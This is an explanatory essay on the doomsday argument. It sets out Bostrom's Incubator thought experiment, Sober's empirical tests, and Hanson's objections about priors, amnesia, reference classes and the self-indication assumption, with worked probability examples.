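To test whether time makes a difference, Bostrom described two versions of the Incubator, a variant of his experiment with a machine, a coin and 100 numbered cells. The machine creates one person in each of the first ten cells if the coin lands tails, and one in each of the 100 cells if it lands heads. Everyone knows the set-up. They don't know their cell number in the morning, but learn it in the afternoon.

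Suppose you learn that you are in one of the first ten cells. Under self-sampling, this is ten times more likely if the coin landed tails and the population is small, so the probability of tails rises from 50% to 10/11, or about 91%.

In the second version the machine creates the people one at a time. The person in cell 1 lives for a day and dies, the person in cell 2 lives the next day, and so on for ten days or a hundred. Cell number is then perfectly correlated with date, as birth rank is. But in the morning you don't know the date either, so you can't use it to work out your cell number. Bostrom gave the same answer of 10/11.

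This is Bostrom's best reply to Sowers. It would be odd to bet differently in the two versions. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption also treats them alike, ending at 50% in both. But the reply doesn't answer the earlier objection that real people never start out ignorant of their date. Bostrom also thought it could be reasonable to go back to 50% after learning the cell number, although for reasons unrelated to time.

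### Testing the assumption

In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* (2003), Sober agreed with Eckhardt and Sowers that no mechanism assigns birth dates at random. Leslie had defended urn analogies as useful even where there is no urn. If an arrow hits you on a small island, you can compare the island to an urn full of map squares to work out whether somebody aimed at you. Sober replied that this works because there is an archer, who either aims or shoots at random. He saw nothing comparable that could have assigned him a date in human history. Bostrom's DNA example suggests that Sober's demand for a random mechanism is too strict, because the 30% figure in that example is reasonable without one.

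Sober's more original claim was that sampling assumptions have testable consequences and that the evidence is against them. Gott's version implies that one in forty repressive regimes that have lasted 50 years will last more than 1,950 years longer, which Sober doubted. But an anonymous referee gave him an example that suits Gott better. Of 44 Broadway shows running when Gott published his paper in 1993, 38 had closed by the start of 2002, and the publication date fell at points spread fairly evenly through their runs. Sober argued that you have to check the assumption for each kind of case.

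Sober tested Leslie's version on clubs. As a child he joined the American Numismatic Association, and much later he joined the American Philosophical Association. If the dates he joined were like random draws from each organisation's lifetime, among organisations of the same age that still exist, the ones he joined earlier should tend to close earlier. He was confident there is no such pattern.

That is probably true, but it doesn't count against Bostrom's version of the argument. Because there are many clubs with many members, the no-outsider requirement removes the shift, as it did for the million alien civilisations, so Bostrom would not expect a pattern either. The test is a bigger problem for Leslie, who rejected that requirement. Sober also questioned whether we lack comparable data for humanity, since biologists know how long many other species have lasted.

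## Hanson on priors, amnesia and the reference class

Eckhardt and Sowers objected that nobody draws us at random, while Hanson objected that believers in the doomsday argument had never set out a complete model. Such a model needs a list of possible states of the world, a prior probability for each state, and an account of which states each person can rule out. Once you have chosen these, you can calculate the posterior. Hanson therefore told Bostrom that anyone who rejects the standard forecasts has to show which of these choices is wrong.

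### Growth by 100,000 or by 2

Hanson imagined that the human population grows exponentially until doom, when it reaches 10ᵈ. His prior made d equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20. The population is now about 10¹⁰. On the standard approach, we learn from this only that d is at least 10, so d is now equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 20. The median is 15, so the population has an even chance of growing at least 100,000-fold before doom.

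Self-sampling on the same prior lowers the chance of at least tenfold growth from 90% to 10%. When a population grows exponentially, the number of people who ever live is roughly proportional to its final size, so you divide the probability of each d by 10ᵈ. The chance that the population will grow by at least a factor G is then about 1/G, and the median growth factor is 2.

Hanson accepted that in any one of these histories most people live within a few doublings of the end. But if you count the people in all the histories his prior allows, most of them live after the population has passed 10¹⁹. Anyone who lives when the population is 10¹⁰ already knows that she is unusually early, just as a fashion magazine editor knows that she hears of fashions before other people do.

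The result also depends on the prior. Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom*, assumed that every total number of humans up to a very high limit was equally probable, and found that self-sampling still left most of the probability on enormous totals. In Hanson's example, a prior that makes every final population up to 10²⁰ equally probable leaves d uniform between 10 and 20 after self-sampling. Hanson reached the same answer by starting with a prior uniform in d and not applying self-sampling. The dispute is therefore about what you should already have taken into account when you adopt the uniform prior over d.

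### Alive, with amnesia

Believers in the argument adopt that prior in an imagined state of amnesia. Suppose you have forgotten when you live, and you think every d from 0 to 20 is equally probable. If you learned that the population was 10¹⁵, you could rule out doom at any smaller population. Learning that it was only 10¹⁰ must therefore make an early doom more probable. As Bostrom later explained, this is because if you knew that news might lower the probability of FEW but could never raise it, you should have lowered it already.

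Hanson agreed that the news should make you more pessimistic, but he rejected starting with the uniform prior. You know that you are alive, and more people live in longer histories. Someone with amnesia should therefore weight each d by 10ᵈ, which puts about 90% of the probability on values above 19. Learning that the population is 10¹⁰ cancels this weighting and leaves d uniform between 10 and 20.

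He illustrated this with a musician who wakes up hung over in a hotel room and remembers only that he is on tour. A quarter of musicians have lasting careers, and each of them spends three times as many days in hotels as a one-hit wonder does. Musicians with lasting careers therefore account for half of all hotel days, so the musician should put his chance of a lasting career at 50%. If one-hit wonders tour once and the others tour three times, and he discovers that this is his first tour, his chance drops to 25%, the proportion among all musicians.

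Bostrom could accept all of this, because both kinds of musician exist in known proportions, like the large and small alien civilisations in his reply to Korb and Oliver. The example becomes controversial only if just one musician exists, and his career had a 25% chance of lasting. Hanson's method still gives the musician a 50% chance of a lasting career when he wakes up, and 25% when he learns that this is his first tour. Self-sampling gives him 25% and then 10%. If we know of no other civilisations, humanity is more like this lone musician.

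Both views then have an awkward implication. On Hanson's view, someone with amnesia can learn something about humanity's future merely from being alive, and under self-sampling she can learn about it from her early place in human history.

Hanson also doubted that the imagined amnesia makes sense. Knowing that you live in a city on Earth is very different from being unable to rule out that you are a hunter-gatherer or a computer mind in space, and he saw no principle for choosing between these kinds of ignorance. Hanson wrote that he found it hard to believe he could forget enough to wonder whether he was a Martian in 2200 and still be Robin Hanson. Bostrom conceded that the thought experiment gradually breaks down in such cases, and said this was why the reference class was a problem.

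### Four small universes

To show what believers seemed to be assuming, Hanson built a model with four positions in space and five moments in time. Each of the 20 slots holds a rock, a monkey, a human or a posthuman. There are four possible universes, equally probable at the start:

| Universe | Rocks | Monkeys | Humans | Posthumans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans never evolve | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
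| Early doom: humans die out at once and monkeys survive | 12 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Late doom: humans displace the monkeys, then all life ends | 14 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Humans become posthumans and fill every position | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

You know you are a human at time 3. The last three universes each have exactly one slot for a human at that time. If the possible states are the universes themselves, you can rule out only the one without humans, and early doom has a probability of 1/3.

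Believers in the doomsday argument add a description of which member of the reference class you are. They divide each universe's prior equally among its members, so a universe with seven members gives each of them a seventh of its prior. If the class consists of humans and posthumans, the probability of early doom is:

1 / (1 + 1/3 + 1/7) = 21/31 = 68%

Hanson printed 72%, but this is his own formula. Other reference classes give other results:

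| Reference class | Early doom | Late doom | Posthumans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Humans and posthumans | 68% | 23% | 10% |
| Monkeys, humans and posthumans | 32% | 43% | 26% |
| All 20 slots, rocks included | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Hanson focused on the early-doom column, where adding monkeys to the reference class removes the shift. But the probability of the posthuman universe falls below 1/3 under every class of only living things. In this model, the choice of class affects which kind of doom looks likely more than it affects how likely a long future for humanity looks.

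Hanson thought people would choose a class that suited them. People who want to think of themselves as educated tend to count everyone with at least their own level of education, then compare this group favourably with everyone else. Similarly, humans who define "creatures like us" as anything at least about as intelligent as we are include posthumans and leave out monkeys. This choice gives early doom its highest probability in the table.

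Hanson also asked how many states to assign to a universe with no members of the class, since we need its prior to learn anything from the fact that humans evolved. Bostrom had a reasonable answer. You first give every universe a prior as if you didn't know that you existed, then rule out the empty ones and rescale the rest. (Aliens were another of Hanson's objections, but Bostrom had already accepted that point through his no-outsider requirement.)

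*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) argues that the choice of reference class makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. In its example, Alice was born in Wales and wonders how the population of Wales compares with that of the United States. She can treat herself as a sample from those two countries, or from the United Kingdom and North America. The formulas look different, but she can write the Welsh share of the larger population as a product of shares, and her birth in Wales is evidence that each of them is large.

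This works for Alice because the unknowns are proportions, and she can choose priors for them. Hanson's model fixes the prior of each universe and the number of creatures in it. The probability of early doom is then 68% with a reference class of humans and posthumans, and falls to 32% when monkeys are added, although both classes include everyone whose fate is in question. The choice of class stops mattering only if you change the priors along with it. The paper doesn't remove the doomsday shift either, because its analysis includes a sampling step that still lowers the probability of larger totals.

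### Souls and rocks

Hanson thought the key objection might be to the doomsday prior, which treats you as equally likely to be any member of the reference class. He found this hard to justify outside "a religious image where souls wait for God to choose their bodies".

Bostrom replied that "I might have been someone else" is only shorthand. You can instead talk about Robin Hanson forgetting certain facts while remaining Robin Hanson, and about the probabilities he would then assign. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* he added that self-sampling doesn't imply that you could have been Leonardo da Vinci. It only determines how confident you should be that you have some property, given the fraction of your reference class that has it. The 2026 paper gives an example that doesn't involve souls, in which a professor writes a program that draws conclusions from its user's memories.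 The professor can't predict which of the world's observers will use it.

These replies answer the objection about souls, but they don't show that the equal probabilities are right. Bostrom's version also relies on the imagined amnesia that Hanson found doubtful.

Hanson instead described the world in physical terms. The atoms that make up a human could have made up a monkey or a rock, so in that sense "I could have been a rock". He let "I" occupy any of the 20 slots in any of the four universes and gave all 80 states the same prior. One state in each of the last three universes fits being a human at time 3, so the probability of early doom returns to 1/3.

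Bostrom thought these states made no sense. He argued that if a world contains only ten identical rocks, there is no fact about which of them is you. Amnesia doesn't help, he said, because if you forgot everything except that you were a material object, nobody would be left to assign a probability. Hanson answered that a class of animals, primates or conscious minds would exclude rocks and still be less biased than a class of creatures at least as clever as humans.

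*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* partly agrees with Hanson, since it allows treating a particular rock as representative of rocks. *Antropocentric Bias* finds that a standard thought experiment about observers still works with coloured balls in place of the observers. But in both cases a person has singled out the rock or the ball, whereas Bostrom objected that in a world of rocks, nothing singles out one of them as "I".

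Bostrom also tried a counterexample. In it, two worlds are equally probable, one with 100 humans and the other with 100 humans and a million stones. Knowing that you are human shouldn't affect what you believe about the stones. But if you might have been a stone, you were certain to be human in the first world and had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human in the second, so you should be almost sure that there are no stones.

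Hanson replied that his method gives equal priors to slots rather than worlds. The world with stones has about 10,000 times as many slots, so it starts out that much more probable, and learning that you are human makes the two worlds equally probable. The method gives the sensible answer only by overriding Bostrom's stipulation that the worlds were equally probable to begin with. Hanson admits in his essay that the method is difficult to use when universes differ in their number of slots.

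### Self-indication under another name

In his closing message, Bostrom wrote that Hanson had accepted the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Bostrom considered this consistent but implausible. Hanson resisted the label, saying that he only knew how to reason with states, priors and information.

Suppose you start with the 80 equally likely states in Hanson's model and learn only that you are human. Of the seven human states, one belongs to early doom, three to late doom and three to the posthuman universe, so the probabilities are 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. Each universe has gained probability in proportion to the number of humans in it, as self-indication requires. If you then learn that you are at time 3, each universe has one state left. The probability of early doom rises from 1/7 to 1/3, but this only undoes the earlier change.

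So Bostrom was right about the 80-state model. Hanson (1998) wrote in *Doomsday Example*, which has an earlier version of the model, that knowing you are alive and smart suggests a universe where intelligence prospers.

Hanson said he would go back to using universes alone as states if the 80-state approach failed. That would avoid self-indication, but he would lose his answer to the amnesia argument. A human with amnesia could rule out only the universe without humans, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Learning that she was at time 4 would then rule out early doom, while learning that she was at time 3 would change nothing. She would know in advance that the news could lower the probability of early doom but never raise it, which is the incoherence Bostrom described. Hanson can avoid this only by giving more weight to universes with more people.

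That weighting has a serious problem. If there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many humans, self-indication makes it certain that it does. Hanson listed the problem in his essay, and on the mailing list he accepted that we are most probably in an infinite universe if one is possible. Bostrom replied that most people don't think they can work out the size of the universe by reasoning alone, so they can't have been using Hanson's prior.

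The problem also arises in finite universes. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom imagined two physical theories that the evidence supports equally well, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells the physicists not to bother with their experiment, because self-indication already favours the theory with more observers by a trillion to one.

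Bostrom thought Hanson should have been the last person to make this mistake. In a paper on the origin of life, Hanson had warned against concluding from Earth's history that intelligent life usually evolves quickly, since nobody would be here to ask if it had evolved too slowly. Hanson answered that there are two effects of very different strength. Intelligent life on Earth took about half of the time available, which counts heavily against a typical time much shorter than that. Much longer typical times also lose probability, but only in proportion to the share of planets where intelligent life evolves in time: about 10% if the typical time is ten times the period available, and about 1% if it is 100 times. Hanson said his paper had focused on the stronger effect, but admitted that both exist.

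### More than one reasonable reference class

Bostrom wanted to reject the doomsday shift without accepting self-indication, so he applied self-sampling to observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's life. Under his strong self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. That class can change as you learn things.

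The Incubator shows the difference this makes. There are ten people if the coin lands tails and 100 if it lands heads. We count one moment for each person in the morning, when they don't know their cell, and one in the afternoon, when they do. You have just learned that you are in cell 7.

- If all these moments form a single class, yours is one of 20 on tails and one of 200 on heads. The probability of tails is 10/11, as before.
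- If the class contains only people who have learned that they are in one of the first ten cells, your moment is one of ten whichever way the coin landed. The probability of tails stays at 1/2.

The second answer seems to break the rules of probability. In the morning you would have said that if you are in cell 7, the probability of tails is 10/11. Bostrom defends the answer by saying that you have lost a piece of information as well as gained one, because you can no longer truthfully think "I don't know which cell I am in". Such a loss is usually irrelevant, but he argued that you may treat it as relevant here.

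This defence is not entirely convincing. Suppose that in the morning you agree to a bet that seems fair to you: you win $1 on tails and lose $10 on heads, but the bet is off unless you are in one of the first ten cells. In the afternoon you learn that you are in cell 7 and bet $5.50 on heads at even odds, which also seems fair. Together, the two bets lose you $4.50 whichever way the coin landed. McCutcheon made a similar complaint about Eckhardt's shooting room. But Bostrom's position is safer for birth ranks, because we have always known our century and so never accepted odds that could conflict with the ones we accept now.

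Bostrom thought that some reference classes were unacceptable. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, he rejected the narrowest one, which contains only moments that you can't tell apart from your own. Using that class would defeat his own argument from cosmology, which tests theories of a vast universe by the fraction of observers who would see what we see. If the class leaves out everyone who sees something different, that fraction is 100% on every theory in which anyone sees what we see.

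The class therefore has to include some people whose evidence differs from ours. But Bostrom saw no rule requiring us to include people in the distant future, who will already know that humanity didn't end early. The probability of FEW stays at its prior of 5% if we leave them out and rises to 98% if we include them. He considered both choices reasonable, so he judged the doomsday argument inconclusive.

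Two papers challenge this compromise from opposite sides. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) argues that anyone who rejects self-indication has to accept the doomsday argument, along with even stranger conclusions. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) goes further than Bostrom in the other direction, arguing that rationality never dictates how confident you should be about a purely self-locating question, such as which of several observers you are, and that in practice these probabilities only reflect our goals.
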